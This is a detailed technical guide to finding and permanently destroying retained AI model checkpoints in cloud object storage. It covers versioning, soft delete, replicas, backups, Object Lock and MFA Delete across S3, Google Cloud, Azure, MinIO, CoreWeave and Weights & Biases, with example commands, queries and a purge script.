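Some Azure accounts have a hierarchical namespace, in which folders exist as separate objects instead of being part of a blob's name. These accounts don't support versioning, and their soft delete protects against deletion but not overwriting. An engineer can also bypass soft delete by setting an expiry date on a file instead of deleting it, because Azure doesn't keep a soft-deleted copy when the file expires.

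Containers have a separate soft delete setting. Microsoft (2021) announced that new accounts created in the portal would have it turned on, with a seven-day retention period. Restoring a container also restores its blobs, versions and snapshots, according to Microsoft's *Soft delete for containers*. Users can restore a container only under its original name, so they cannot restore it if a new container has that name.

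### Removing soft-deleted data early on Azure

Azure has an optional permanent delete feature that removes soft-deleted data before its retention period ends. It works only on snapshots and versions (Deeksha_S_A, 2024, *Permanent Delete of Soft deleted Snapshot and Versions*, Microsoft blog post). An administrator must first enable it for the account. An engineer can then delete a soft-deleted version by adding `deletetype=permanent` to the request or by using Microsoft's AzCopy tool with the `--permanent-delete` option.

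That doesn't help with the example run if the account has no versioning, because each deleted shard is then an ordinary soft-deleted blob. A script on a Microsoft blog also handles those blobs, but according to its instructions, soft delete must be turned off before the script runs, or the data will return to the soft-deleted state. This order works because, under the documented rules, any deletion made after soft delete is turned off is permanent, so an engineer can restore a blob and then delete it again.

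The same method doesn't work on Google Cloud, where restoring an object creates a new copy and deleting that copy doesn't affect the soft-deleted original. A company that has to destroy weights on short notice can do so on Azure with some extra work, but on Google Cloud it can do so only if it turned off soft delete before deleting them.

### MinIO on a company's own servers

Some teams run object storage on their own hardware, often with MinIO, the S3-compatible software described above. Versioning is off in a new bucket unless an administrator enables it. According to Pigsty's copy of the MinIO documentation, deletes work as they do in S3, so they are permanent while versioning is off.

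MinIO's command-line tool can show old versions and remove them:

```
# Show all versions and delete markers
mc ls --versions --recursive ALIAS/BUCKET/run7/

# Permanently delete every version under this prefix
mc rm --versions --recursive --force ALIAS/BUCKET/run7/
```

The second command also deletes the current versions, so in the example run it would destroy the five checkpoints the team wants to keep.

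MinIO's lifecycle rules can delete old versions automatically, but they depend on a background scanner that slows down for ordinary reads and writes. The scanner may therefore be slowest during a training job, when the cluster is busiest and the cleanup script is hiding 12 checkpoints a day. MinIO sets no deadline for the scanner, so the team has to check the version listing to confirm that the old versions are gone.

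Since May 2024, MinIO has also had a lifecycle option that removes all versions of a deleted file after a set number of days. This suits step-numbered checkpoints because it acts only on deleted files. It wouldn't help with a job that overwrites `run7/latest/`, since those files always have a current version.

MinIO archived its public code repository in April 2026 and marks it as no longer maintained. Its last public open-source release dates from October 2025, according to SILO, a community fork still under development. A team that still stores its weights on that release gets no further security fixes from MinIO. MinIO now directs users to its successor product, AIStor, and MinIO's *Objects and Versioning* describes the same delete behavior for AIStor.

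When a user deletes a file from Ceph, another self-hosted system, the data remains until a background process called garbage collection removes it. According to Ceph's configuration reference, garbage collection can fall behind under some workloads, especially those that store many files only briefly. A training job that keeps only its newest five checkpoints fits that description.

### CoreWeave's object store and its caches

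CoreWeave rents out GPU clusters for AI work and offers an S3-compatible object store. Its *Versioned buckets* explains that customers can enable versioning only through a second request after creating a bucket, so deletes are permanent until they do.

CoreWeave's *Configure bucket lifecycle policies* includes an example "ML training retention policy" that expires everything under `checkpoints/` after 14 days. The example has no rule for noncurrent versions, so if a customer has enabled versioning, it hides the weights without deleting them, just as on S3. The same page explains that a versioned bucket also needs `NoncurrentVersionExpiration`, but somebody who copies only the example could easily miss this.

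CoreWeave refuses to delete a bucket that still contains anything, including old versions, delete markers and unfinished uploads. The error `BucketNotEmpty` on a bucket that looks empty is therefore a sign of hidden data. According to CoreWeave's *Empty and delete a bucket*, unfinished uploads are the most common cause. Once a bucket is deleted, nobody can recover it or its contents, whereas Google would keep both restorable for a week.

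Weights can also remain outside the bucket. CoreWeave runs a cache called LOTA on every machine in a customer's cluster, and each machine contributes 1 TiB of local disk by default. When a program reads a file through LOTA, the cache stores the parts it fetched to speed up later reads. CoreWeave's *Local Object Transport Accelerator (LOTA)* describes how LOTA drops the least recently used data when it needs space, but mentions no step that clears a file's cached parts when somebody deletes the file.

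Only reads fill this cache, so most checkpoints in the example run would never enter it. The exceptions are the checkpoints that a job loads after a crash. CoreWeave suggests loading the newest checkpoint into the cache before replacement machines start, to shorten the interruption. One 14 TB checkpoint would fit on 13 machines, and a cluster large enough to train a trillion-parameter model would have many more machines than that.

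LOTA checks each request with the storage service, so an ordinary read of a deleted file should fail even if parts of the file are still in the cache. However, CoreWeave warns that node administrators can reach decrypted data and that hostile software in the same cluster could download data from the cache. Programs can keep a particular read out of the cache by setting the `Cache-Control` header to `no-store`, though this slows loading.

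### Experiment trackers

Weights & Biases (W&B) is a widely used experiment tracker, a tool that records the settings and results of each training run. It can also store checkpoints as files, which it calls artifacts. Some customers have W&B keep these files in a bucket they own. With this setup, deleting a checkpoint in W&B starts a longer process than deleting it directly from the bucket.

When a user deletes a checkpoint, W&B first updates its own records, so the checkpoint disappears from the app, and a background job removes the files from the bucket later. W&B's *Manage bucket storage and costs* describes this cleanup as best-effort and does not guarantee when a file will be gone. Cleanup takes longer for runs with many files, such as those with checkpoints split into 1,000 pieces. Until the job deletes them, the weights remain in the bucket as current files, so anyone who can read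 the bucket can download them without looking for old versions.

On systems that customers manage themselves, artifact cleanup also requires an administrator to set `GORILLA_ARTIFACT_GC_ENABLED` and the bucket to meet the storage provider's requirements, such as versioning or soft delete. If the administrator never sets the variable, the files stay in the bucket even after users delete the artifacts in the app.

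The second condition means that W&B's cleanup may depend on the features that keep deleted data recoverable. This is a sensible precaution against a faulty cleanup job, but it delays permanent deletion. On Google Cloud with the default soft delete, a checkpoint that W&B takes three days to remove stays restorable for ten days in total. In a versioned S3 bucket without a lifecycle rule for noncurrent versions, the weights could remain indefinitely after W&B deletes them.

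A separate setting, `GORILLA_DATA_RETENTION_PERIOD`, controls how long W&B keeps the data of deleted runs, but it doesn't affect artifacts. A team that stored some checkpoints as run files and others as artifacts therefore has two settings to check. W&B allows customers to remove weights quickly by deleting the files directly from the bucket, although the bucket's versioning or soft delete still applies.

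### Defaults and removal by service

"No limit" in this table means that the data stays until somebody or a lifecycle rule removes it.

| Service and feature | Default | Longest retention | How to list hidden data | How to remove it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 versioning | Off | No limit | `aws s3api list-object-versions` | Version delete |
| Google Cloud soft delete | On, 7 days | 90 days | `gcloud storage ls --soft-deleted` | Not possible |
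| Google Cloud versioning | Off | No limit | `gcloud storage ls --all-versions` | Delete the version, with soft delete already off |
| Azure blob soft delete | On if created in the portal, otherwise off | 365 days | List Blobs with `include=deleted` | Permanent delete for versions and snapshots; for other blobs, turn soft delete off, restore and delete again |
| Azure versioning | Off | No limit | List Blobs with `include=versions` | Delete the version, with soft delete already off |
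| MinIO versioning | Off | No limit | `mc ls --versions` | `mc rm --versions` |
| CoreWeave versioning | Off | No limit | `rclone lsl --s3-versions` | Version delete, or `rclone backend cleanup-hidden` for all old versions |
| W&B artifact cleanup, self-managed | Off until an administrator enables it | No limit | List the bucket itself | Delete the files in the bucket, then any versions or soft-deleted copies |

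## Finding retained weights and why they go unnoticed

The commands in the table above list hidden data in a bucket that somebody already suspects, but a company with hundreds of buckets first has to work out which ones to check. An engineer can look at stored data on S3 in at least seven ways. For the example run in a versioned bucket with no lifecycle rule, some of these methods show 70 TB and others show 5,040 TB.

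### What each view counts

| View | What it counts | What it misses | Delay | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listing | Current files | Old versions, unfinished uploads | None | Available |
| Version listing | All versions and delete markers | Unfinished uploads | None | Available |
| CloudWatch bucket size | All versions and unfinished uploads, as one total per storage class | Which files they are | Daily | On |
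| Bill | All versions, by storage class and region | Which files or versions they are | Monthly, with daily figures in usage reports | On |
| Storage Lens | Separate totals for current versions, noncurrent versions and unfinished uploads | File names, expired versions awaiting removal | Daily | On |
| S3 Inventory | Every version, if configured to | Unfinished uploads | Daily or weekly | Off |
| S3 Metadata live inventory table | Every version | Unfinished uploads, replication status | Usually under an hour | Off |

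The S3 console's "Calculate total size" button skips old versions and unfinished uploads, as the ordinary listing does, according to AWS's *Why is there a discrepancy in storage and size metrics*. It would therefore also report 70 TB, so it can't reveal the data missing from the listing.

The version listing is immediate and covers every completed file, but it is long. S3 returns at most 1,000 entries per request, so listing the example bucket's 360,000 versions and 355,000 delete markers takes 715 requests, which is manageable for one bucket but slow for a whole company.

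CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, reports each bucket's size daily as `BucketSizeBytes`. AWS's *Metrics and dimensions* defines this metric as the size of all current and noncurrent objects plus the parts of unfinished uploads. Another metric, `NumberOfObjects`, also counts delete markers and would be 715,000 for the example bucket, where an ordinary listing shows 5,000 files.

Storage Lens, S3's own reporting tool, is the best place to start. AWS's *Understanding Amazon S3 Storage Lens* describes a default dashboard that covers the whole account and updates daily unless someone has disabled it. The free version reports current, noncurrent and unfinished-upload bytes separately, but shows only 14 days of history. It doesn't cover directory buckets.

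S3 Inventory writes a daily or weekly report, with one row per object, to a bucket the team chooses. The team has to set it up for each bucket, and the first report can take 48 hours (AWS's *Cataloging and analyzing your data with S3 Inventory*). To include old versions, `IncludedObjectVersions` must be set to `All`. If it is set to `Current`, the report lists the same 5,000 files as the ordinary listing. It also omits the columns for version IDs and delete markers (AWS's *InventoryConfiguration*). Since April 2026, Inventory has also covered directory buckets, which can't hold old versions but can hold forgotten current checkpoints (AWS's *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports S3 Inventory*, 2026).

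An inventory report needs protection too. It can include version IDs, so someone who can read old versions but can't list them could find A1 there.

S3 Metadata keeps similar information in tables that an engineer can query at any time. By default it creates only a journal table, which records uploads, changes and deletions made after setup, so it misses checkpoints already in the bucket. The optional live inventory table covers all objects and their versions. To build it, S3 first scans the bucket, which takes 15 minutes to several hours and costs extra (AWS's *Discovering your data with S3 Metadata tables*). Teams that set up S3 Metadata before July 15, 2025 have to delete and re-create the configuration to add this table (AWS's *Enabling or disabling live inventory tables*).

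### The size-difference test

The basic test subtracts the size of the current files from the size of everything stored. These commands get both numbers:

```
# Bytes in current files
aws s3 ls s3://BUCKET --recursive --summarize | tail -2

# Bytes stored in the Standard class, including old versions
aws cloudwatch get-metric-statistics --namespace AWS/S3 \
  --metric-name BucketSizeBytes --statistics Average --unit Bytes \
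  --start-time 2026-10-05T00:00:00Z --end-time 2026-10-06T00:00:00Z \
  --period 86400 --region REGION \
  --dimensions Name=BucketName,Value=BUCKET \
               Name=StorageType,Value=StandardStorage
```

For the example run, the first command reports 70 TB and the second reports 5,040 TB. An ordinary listing doesn't show the other 4,970 TB.

The second command can miss hidden checkpoints because CloudWatch reports each storage class separately. If a lifecycle rule had moved the 355 hidden checkpoints to Deep Archive, the Standard figure would be 70 TB, the same as the listing. An engineer has to repeat the command for every class the bucket might use, with `DeepArchiveStorage` for Deep Archive, and add up the results.

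Storage Lens can then attribute the difference. Its figures use binary units, in which a terabyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes, while CloudWatch uses decimal units by default:

| Storage Lens metric | Decimal units | Binary units |
|---|---|---|
| Total storage | 5,040 TB | 4,584 TB |
| Current version bytes | 70 TB | 64 TB |
| Noncurrent version bytes | 4,970 TB | 4,520 TB |
| Incomplete multipart upload bytes | 0 | 0 |
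| Delete marker bytes | 9 MB | 9 MB |

Comparing CloudWatch's 5,040 with Storage Lens's 4,584 produces a false gap of 456 TB, or about 33 checkpoints. Comparing both figures in bytes avoids this error.

Noncurrent versions explain the whole difference in the example. In another bucket, the cause might be unfinished uploads, which can take up to 14 TB for each save that a crash interrupts. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, traced one customer's mismatch to unfinished uploads and added a lifecycle rule that cleared them within days. `aws s3api list-multipart-uploads --bucket BUCKET` lists such uploads by key.

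Any difference that remains unexplained is likely due to timing. The example job writes 168 TB a day, so a listing taken this afternoon won't match a total measured yesterday. The test is easier to run a couple of days after training stops.

Lifecycle rules can cause another mismatch. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Storage Lens metrics glossary*, Storage Lens leaves out versions that have expired but that S3 hasn't removed yet. AWS recommends Storage Lens over CloudWatch for tracking the effects of lifecycle rules, which makes sense for costs because AWS no longer charges for expired versions. But the noncurrent bytes it reports can fall to zero while some of the weights' data is still in the bucket. S3 Inventory does include expired versions until S3 removes them.

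A bucket may still contain deleted weights even if the difference between the two totals is zero. If an engineer copied a checkpoint to another name before the script deleted the original, the copy is a current file and both totals include it.

### A query for large old versions

Once the totals point to a bucket, an inventory report can identify the files. This query runs in Athena, AWS's service for searching files in S3 with SQL. It assumes that somebody has set up a table called `checkpoint_inventory` over the reports, with AWS's usual column names and all versions included:

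```
SELECT key,
       version_id,
       size / 1e9 AS size_gb,
       date_diff('day', last_modified_date, current_timestamp) AS age_days
FROM checkpoint_inventory
WHERE dt = 'REPORT-DATE'
  AND is_latest = false
  AND is_delete_marker = false
  AND size > 1000000000
ORDER BY last_modified_date DESC;
```

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `SELECT key` | Shows the file's full name |
| `version_id` | Shows the ID that a later version delete will need |
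| `size / 1e9` | Converts bytes to decimal gigabytes |
| `date_diff(...)` | Gives the days since the job wrote the file, not since the script hid it |
| `FROM` | Names the table |
| `WHERE dt` | Picks one report; without it, every daily report adds the same versions again |
| `is_latest = false` | Keeps only noncurrent versions |
| `is_delete_marker = false` | Drops the extra markers that a retrying script leaves |
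| `size > 1000000000` | Drops files of 1 GB or less |
| `ORDER BY` | Puts the newest, and usually most valuable, weights first |

For the example run, the query returns 355,000 rows of 14 GB each. Grouping the rows by `regexp_extract(key, 'run7/step-[0-9]+')` and summing their sizes reduces them to 355 rows of 14 TB, one per checkpoint. If a job splits each checkpoint into 20,000 files of about 700 MB, the query's size limit excludes all of them. Removing the limit and summing sizes per checkpoint makes these checkpoints easy to spot.

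The same query won't work unchanged on the live inventory table, which has no `is_latest` column. AWS's *S3 Metadata live inventory tables schema* lists a `sequence_number` instead, which is larger for newer entries under the same key. AWS's *Example metadata table queries* ranks each key's entries by that number and treats the highest as current. The ranking has to include delete markers. If the engineer filters them out first, A1 becomes the newest entry under its key, and the query labels every hidden checkpoint in the example as current.

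Two optional columns in S3 Inventory can help explain why an old version is still there. The replication status column is useful because lifecycle rules skip versions whose replication has failed. The other column gives the date on which a lifecycle rule will expire the object, and is empty if no rule applies. AWS doesn't specify whether S3 fills in that date for noncurrent versions, so an engineer should check a noncurrent version that a working rule covers before taking an empty date to mean that no rule applies.

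Inventory reports can miss recent uploads and deletions, so AWS recommends requesting an object's metadata before acting on its row in the report. CoreWeave's object store offers a similar report with the same kinds of version columns, so this search also works there with minor changes.

### Replicas, other accounts and backups

Searching the source bucket does not reveal its replicas. The replication configuration lists only the current destinations, so in the earlier example it omits the bucket that received the first 180 checkpoints. Storage Lens has a free metric, "Replicated storage bytes destination", that measures replicated data in the bucket that received it. Ranking buckets by this metric should show the forgotten bucket and its 2,520 TB, even though no rule points to it anymore.

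If an inventory of the source lists old versions with the status `COMPLETED`, S3 copied them somewhere, whatever the current configuration. To find the copies in the destination, the engineer should remove the `is_latest` condition from the query and look for rows with the status `REPLICA`. With delete marker replication off, the replicas are current versions, so a search for old versions would return nothing.

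The default Storage Lens dashboard covers only one account. A company that groups its accounts under AWS Organizations can create a dashboard for all of them, though a new dashboard can take up to 48 hours to show data. The paid tier counts replication rules that copy to other accounts and rules whose destination is no longer valid. It can't show a destination in an account outside the organization. For such a destination, the engineer has to get the account number from the replication rule and ask the account's owner for an inventory.

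Backup services need a separate search. AWS notes that a customer may be able to recover expired objects through AWS Backup, a service that stores its copies in vaults outside the bucket. None of the seven views of the source bucket includes them. This command lists the backups of one bucket:

```
aws backup list-recovery-points-by-resource \
  --resource-arn arn:aws:s3:::BUCKET
```

The command covers one account and region, so the engineer has to repeat it wherever a backup plan sends copies. Third-party backup products have their own catalogs. An engineer can look for these products by checking which outside roles can read the checkpoint bucket.

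### Copies under new names

A researcher might copy a checkpoint to `eval/best-model/` to test it, or to a personal bucket before the script deletes the original. The copy has a new key and a new version ID, so searching for the original's key or version ID won't find it, and S3 doesn't link the two.

Size is the easiest thing to match. Inventory gives it in exact bytes, and few unrelated files have exactly the same size as a 14 GB shard. This query searches another bucket's inventory for files that match any shard from the run:

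```
SELECT key, version_id, size, e_tag
FROM other_bucket_inventory
WHERE dt = 'REPORT-DATE'
  AND size IN (SELECT size FROM checkpoint_inventory
               WHERE dt = 'REPORT-DATE'
                 AND key LIKE 'run7/%'
                 AND size > 1000000000);
```

The engineer has to save the list of sizes before purging the originals, or they will have nothing to compare against. A size match also can't identify the checkpoint, because shard 417 has the same number of parameters at every step. All 360 saves of it may be the same length, and a shard from another run of the same model may be that length too.

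A checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents, can settle which save a retained file is. S3 Inventory includes one such value, the ETag. Matching ETags are good evidence of a copy, but identical files can have different ETags. AWS warns that whether an ETag is an MD5 hash of the data depends on how the file was uploaded and encrypted. For a multipart upload, S3 computes the ETag from the parts, so it changes with the part size. A 14 GB shard uploaded in 8 MiB parts has 1,669 parts. If a researcher's tool copies it in 64 MiB parts, the copy has 209 parts and a different ETag, even though every byte is the same.

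S3 can also store a separate checksum such as SHA-256 or CRC32. Inventory lists only the algorithm, so the engineer has to request each value with `aws s3api head-object --checksum-mode ENABLED`. Two values can be compared only if they come from the same algorithm, and some multipart checksums depend on the part size, as ETags do. If no checksums can be compared, the engineer can read the same megabyte from the middle of both files instead of reading them in full. Training changes the weights at nearly every step, so a long exact match there almost certainly means a copy.

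Searching by size or checksum won't find a copy if somebody changed the data. Extracting the 16-bit weights from the example checkpoint leaves 2 TB, and reducing them to 4 bits leaves about 500 GB. Compressing the files or splitting them differently also changes the size of each file. The engineer can look for folders with roughly the right total size, but asking the people who worked on the run is probably more productive. If the journal table was on when someone made the copies, it also shows who uploaded each file and from which IP address.

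### Why nobody notices

Researchers work with current files. They list the bucket, see five checkpoints and load the newest. The console's size button shows the 70 TB they expect, so they have no reason to look further.

The finance team sees a larger number but can't tell what it consists of. AWS's billing codes divide storage by class and region, with no code for old versions, so all 5,040 TB appear under `TimedStorage-ByteHrs`, the code for S3 Standard. A downloadable usage report breaks storage down by bucket but no further. The accountant would have to ask a researcher whether 5,040 TB is right for that bucket, and the researcher would have to know to expect 70 TB.

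The charge also rises gradually, because AWS bills for average storage over the month and the bucket fills steadily during the run. If the run takes up one billing month, the average is about 2,520 TB and the charge is about $49,800. The full $99,100 appears a month later, after the team has moved on. Even that is only about 0.13 percent of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

Moving the hidden checkpoints to Deep Archive cuts the charge to about $4,600 a month but does not reduce the quantity of data stored. The bill lists this data under the Deep Archive usage code, `TimedStorage-GDA-ByteHrs`, at about 4.6 million GB-months. Sorting the bill by quantity is therefore a better way to find forgotten weights than sorting it by cost.

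Storage Lens would reveal the problem to somebody who knew where to look. AWS's *Using Amazon S3 Storage Lens to optimize your storage costs* suggests that an account with more than 10 percent of its bytes in noncurrent versions may be keeping too many. The example bucket is at 98.6 percent, but the threshold applies to the whole account, which would stay just below it if it held another 45 PB of current data. Ranking individual buckets by their noncurrent share is a much better test, and it is free.

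Automatic warnings are less useful here. The paid tier of Storage Lens flags a metric as an outlier when it is more than two standard deviations from its average over the last 30 days. Storage that grows by the same amount every day for a month is at most about 1.8 standard deviations above its average, however fast it grows. A new run would probably trigger the warning in its first weeks, when people expect storage to grow, and then stop triggering it. After the run, the total is flat, so it doesn't trigger the warning either. Storage Lens also warns of changes of around 20 percent, but only for metrics that normally change less often.

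The paid tier also counts each bucket's lifecycle rules, but this count can suggest that noncurrent versions are being deleted when they aren't. A rule that retains one newer version counts as an expiration rule for noncurrent versions, although it would never delete a step-numbered checkpoint. A drop in noncurrent bytes is better evidence that a rule works than the rule's existence.

Tinybird, which runs large database clusters on object storage, reported finding several petabytes of S3 objects that nothing was reading. Its storage bill fell by about 45 percent after it deleted them. The objects were database files, not model weights. Tinybird's software lets several servers share one stored file and deletes the file only when no server refers to it. When Tinybird removed a server, some of that server's references stayed behind, so the software never deleted the files. They were current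 objects in S3, not old versions, so neither the size-difference test nor the query for old versions would have found them. To find them, Tinybird had to compare what was stored with what its databases still used.

That comparison went wrong at first because the step that listed the files in use sometimes timed out without an error. The cleanup tool then deleted live data that was missing from the list. Tinybird recovered everything from backups, but the search was much harder than it had expected. In a search for retained weights, a silent timeout would more likely leave data undiscovered. A bucket missing from the list would keep its checkpoints, and no "file not found" error would alert anyone. Before treating the search as complete, an engineer should therefore compare the list of buckets searched with the full list of buckets in every account, and the number of rows in each inventory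 with CloudWatch's object count.

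## Purging the weights and proving they are gone

Once an engineer knows which buckets hold the weights, destroying the weights takes only a few hundred requests. It is harder to do the steps in the right order and to show afterwards that they worked.

The example run's source bucket has versioning on and no lifecycle rule. The team wants to keep the newest five checkpoints and destroy the other 355.

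### The order of a purge

| Step | Reason for doing it at this point |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop the training job, the cleanup script and anything else that writes to the bucket | The purge works from a list, and would miss a file written after the engineer made it |
| 2. Deny reads of old versions | Somebody who hears about the purge could otherwise copy a checkpoint first |
| 3. Wait for pending replication to finish, then remove the replication rule | A late copy could arrive in the second bucket after the engineer has checked it |
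| 4. List the versions in every bucket and save the lists | The version IDs and replication statuses disappear from S3 along with the versions |
| 5. Delete the data versions by ID | The delete markers still hide anything that the purge hasn't reached |
| 6. Remove the delete markers | They no longer hide any data |
| 7. Abort unfinished uploads | The version listing doesn't show them |
| 8. List everything again | A failed request may have left something behind |

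On Google Cloud and Azure, the engineer also has to turn off soft delete before step 5, or the deleted files stay restorable until the retention period ends.

A bucket policy can enforce the first two steps:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "FreezeRun7",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": [
        "s3:PutObject",
        "s3:GetObjectVersion",
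        "s3:DeleteObjectVersion"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::BUCKET/run7/*",
      "Condition": {
        "ArnNotEquals": { "aws:PrincipalArn": "PURGE-ROLE-ARN" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

Denying `s3:PutObject` stops uploads, even from a machine everyone forgot to shut down. The other two denials stop people from reading old versions by ID or removing the delete markers that hide them. Researchers can still read the five current checkpoints. S3 uses a separate permission to read versions for replication, so the policy doesn't interrupt copies in progress.

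The `Condition` line exempts the role that will carry out the purge. That role needs `s3:DeleteObject` and `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, but it doesn't need to read weights, so the team shouldn't give it `s3:GetObjectVersion`. Applying a new bucket policy replaces the old one, so the engineer should add this statement to the existing policy.

Removing the replication rule in step 3 also prevents new replicas later. According to AWS, Batch Replication can't re-create a replica that was deleted by version ID. However, a job that copies the originals in place creates new versions, which S3 replicates automatically.

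### Why the markers go last

Both orders end with nothing stored under `run7/step-12000/shard-0417`, but they differ in the middle:

| Stage | Data first | Marker first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M1 hides A1 | M1 hides A1 |
| After the first delete | Only M1 remains, and the 14 GB is gone | A1 is the current version, and the file is visible again |
| After the second delete | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose a script removes all 355,000 markers first and then its credentials expire. An ordinary listing now shows all 360 checkpoints, and anyone who can read current files can download them. The policy above doesn't prevent this because it doesn't restrict ordinary reads. A one-day lifecycle rule for noncurrent versions wouldn't delete the restored checkpoints either, because they are current versions.

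An engineer could also restore the weights by accident in the console, by removing the delete markers before deleting the data. According to AWS, the console asks for the words "permanently delete" when somebody removes a marker. It requires the same confirmation for destroying data, so the wording gives no sign that removing a marker can bring the weights back.

### Deleting 355,000 versions in bulk

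Deleting one version per request would take 355,000 requests for the data alone. AWS's *DeleteObjects* describes an operation that accepts up to 1,000 keys at a time, each with an optional version ID. The source bucket therefore needs:

| What the script deletes | Number | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Data versions | 355,000 | 355 |
| Delete markers | 355,000 | 355 |
| Total | 710,000 | 710 |

At one request per second, that takes about 12 minutes. This Python script lists the versions, saves the list, asks for confirmation and deletes the data before the markers:

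```
import boto3, json

BUCKET, OWNER = "BUCKET", "ACCOUNT-ID"
s3 = boto3.client("s3")
data, markers = [], []

pages = s3.get_paginator("list_object_versions")
for page in pages.paginate(Bucket=BUCKET, Prefix="run7/"):
    data += [v for v in page.get("Versions", []) if not v["IsLatest"]]
    markers += page.get("DeleteMarkers", [])

with open("before.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump({"data": data, "markers": markers}, f, default=str)

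print(len(data), "data versions,", len(markers), "markers")
if input("Type purge to continue: ") != "purge":
    raise SystemExit

def purge(items, log_name):
    with open(log_name, "w") as log:
        for i in range(0, len(items), 1000):
            batch = [{"Key": x["Key"], "VersionId": x["VersionId"]}
                     for x in items[i:i + 1000]]
            reply = s3.delete_objects(Bucket=BUCKET,
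                                      ExpectedBucketOwner=OWNER,
                                      Delete={"Objects": batch})
            log.write(json.dumps(reply, default=str) + "\n")
            if reply.get("Errors"):
                raise SystemExit(reply["Errors"][0])

purge(data, "data.log")
purge(markers, "markers.log")
```

The condition `not v["IsLatest"]` protects the five visible checkpoints, because their files are current versions. If the script prints anything other than 355,000 data versions, the engineer should find out why before typing "purge". The script stops at the first batch with an error, so if it fails while deleting data, every marker stays in place.

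S3 can return the overall status 200 for a bulk delete even when it refuses to delete some of the files, so a program has to read the list of errors in the response. AWS's samples make this easy to get wrong. One shows a successful version delete with the status 400 (Bad Request), and another shows a rejected request with 200, apparently by mistake.

S3 also reports a file as deleted if the file wasn't in the bucket. If the engineer runs a saved list against the wrong bucket, S3 may confirm 355,000 deletions without deleting any of the weights. The `ExpectedBucketOwner` setting makes the request fail if the bucket belongs to another account, but it can't catch a mix-up between two buckets in the same account.

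If a script leaves out the version IDs, S3 adds 355,000 more delete markers and destroys nothing, but its response still lists every file under "Deleted". Each entry has `DeleteMarker` set to true and lacks the ID of a deleted data version, so any such entry in `data.log` means that something went wrong. Quiet mode returns only the errors, so the engineer should leave it off and keep the full responses as a record.

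The script needs a change before anyone runs it on a replica bucket. With delete marker replication off, all 360 checkpoints there are current versions, so the condition that protects the five newest would protect the other 355 too. Replicas keep the version IDs of their originals, so the engineer can load the data list from `before.json` and delete those versions from the replica bucket. That takes another 355 requests, or 1,065 for both buckets. If a lifecycle rule has already removed versions from the source, the saved list is incomplete, and the engineer has to list the replica bucket and delete every checkpoint except the five to keep.

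Deleting an unfinished upload takes a separate request, `aws s3api abort-multipart-upload`, with the bucket, key and upload ID that `list-multipart-uploads` returns. A part still arriving can survive the first attempt, so it is worth listing the uploads again a little later.

### Choosing between a script and a lifecycle rule

A lifecycle rule can do the same work without a script. For emptying a whole bucket, AWS recommends rules that also expire current versions. Those rules would destroy the five checkpoints the team wants to keep, so the example run needs the narrower rule from earlier.

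| | Script | Lifecycle rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes | At least 24 to 48 hours, plus a delay with no stated maximum |
| Record | A response for every version, plus CloudTrail if data events are on | Server access logs or event notifications, if somebody turned them on |
| Replication pending or failed | Deletes the source version anyway | Skips the version |
| Likely mistake | A wrong list destroys files at once | A wrong filter matches nothing, or matches too much after a day |
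| With MFA Delete on | Possible with the root user's device | Not possible |

A script is better when the team has to destroy weights by a deadline or show who destroyed them. Lifecycle rules suit routine cleanup. A team can also use both, purging by script and leaving a one-day rule in place to delete any noncurrent version the script missed.

For buckets with many millions of versions, S3 Batch Operations can run a small program on each file in a list. AWS suggests it for deleting versions that failed to replicate. The simpler script is enough for 355,000 versions.

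### Object Lock

Object Lock doesn't interfere with the cleanup script, because S3 still lets a simple delete add a delete marker to a locked file. But the purge fails on locked versions. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that S3 returns 403 (Access Denied) for a request to delete one.

How the engineer can proceed depends on the kind of lock:

| Protection | Who can end it early | What they have to do |
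|---|---|---|
| Retention in governance mode | Anyone with `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` | Add a bypass header to the delete request |
| Retention in compliance mode | Nobody, including the account's root user | Wait, or delete the AWS account |
| Legal hold | Anyone with `s3:PutObjectLegalHold` | Turn off the hold, then delete |

Deleting an object version locked in governance mode requires both permission to bypass retention and the request header `x-amz-bypass-governance-retention: true`. The S3 console sends this header by default, according to AWS re:Post, so a deletion may work in the console but fail in a script. Adding `BypassGovernanceRetention=True` to the `delete_objects` call fixes this. The console's default also means that governance mode offers little protection against accidental deletion by a privileged user in the console.

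Compliance mode can delay a purge for a long time. Suppose the example bucket locks every new file in this mode for 30 days. S3 counts from when the job wrote each file, so at the end of day 31 only the 12 checkpoints from day 1 are unlocked. The other 343 deleted checkpoints, or 4,802 TB, have to stay, and the last of them unlocks on day 60. Shortening the bucket's default period doesn't help, because each version already has its own unlock date.

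The only way to delete the locked versions before the lock expires is to delete the AWS account, along with everything else in it. AWS lets customers reopen a closed account for 90 days, so waiting out a 30-day lock is quicker. In the meantime, the team can deny reads of the locked versions, since Object Lock prevents deletion but doesn't guarantee read access.

Anyone with `s3:PutObjectRetention` can extend a lock, and in compliance mode nobody can then shorten it. A careless or hostile colleague could lock A1 for ten years, and the company could not delete those weights before then without closing its account. A bucket policy can set a maximum retention period with the condition `s3:object-lock-remaining-retention-days`, which is sensible for any checkpoint bucket that uses Object Lock.

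S3 also offers variable retention, which keeps a file locked for a chosen period after somebody releases its "event hold". If the period is 30 days and the team releases the hold on day 31, the lock ends on day 61. Cutting the period to seven days just before the release doesn't shorten the lock, because S3 never moves the end date earlier.

A legal hold has no end date and is independent of any retention period, so a version with both stays locked until the hold is removed and the retention period expires. An engineer with permission to remove a hold should still ask the legal department first, because a court or regulator may require the company to keep the files.

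When S3 replicates a locked version, it also applies the same retention to the replica, even if the destination bucket has a different default (AWS). The engineer should check each replica separately, because somebody may have extended its retention or put a legal hold on it. Running `aws s3api head-object` with a version ID shows the retention mode and end date, and any legal hold.

### MFA Delete

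MFA Delete requires a code from an authentication device for every version delete and for any change to the bucket's versioning setting. According to AWS's *Deleting an object from an MFA delete-enabled bucket*, only the account's root user can then delete versions, and they can't do it through the console. If a bulk delete request has no code, S3 rejects the whole request.

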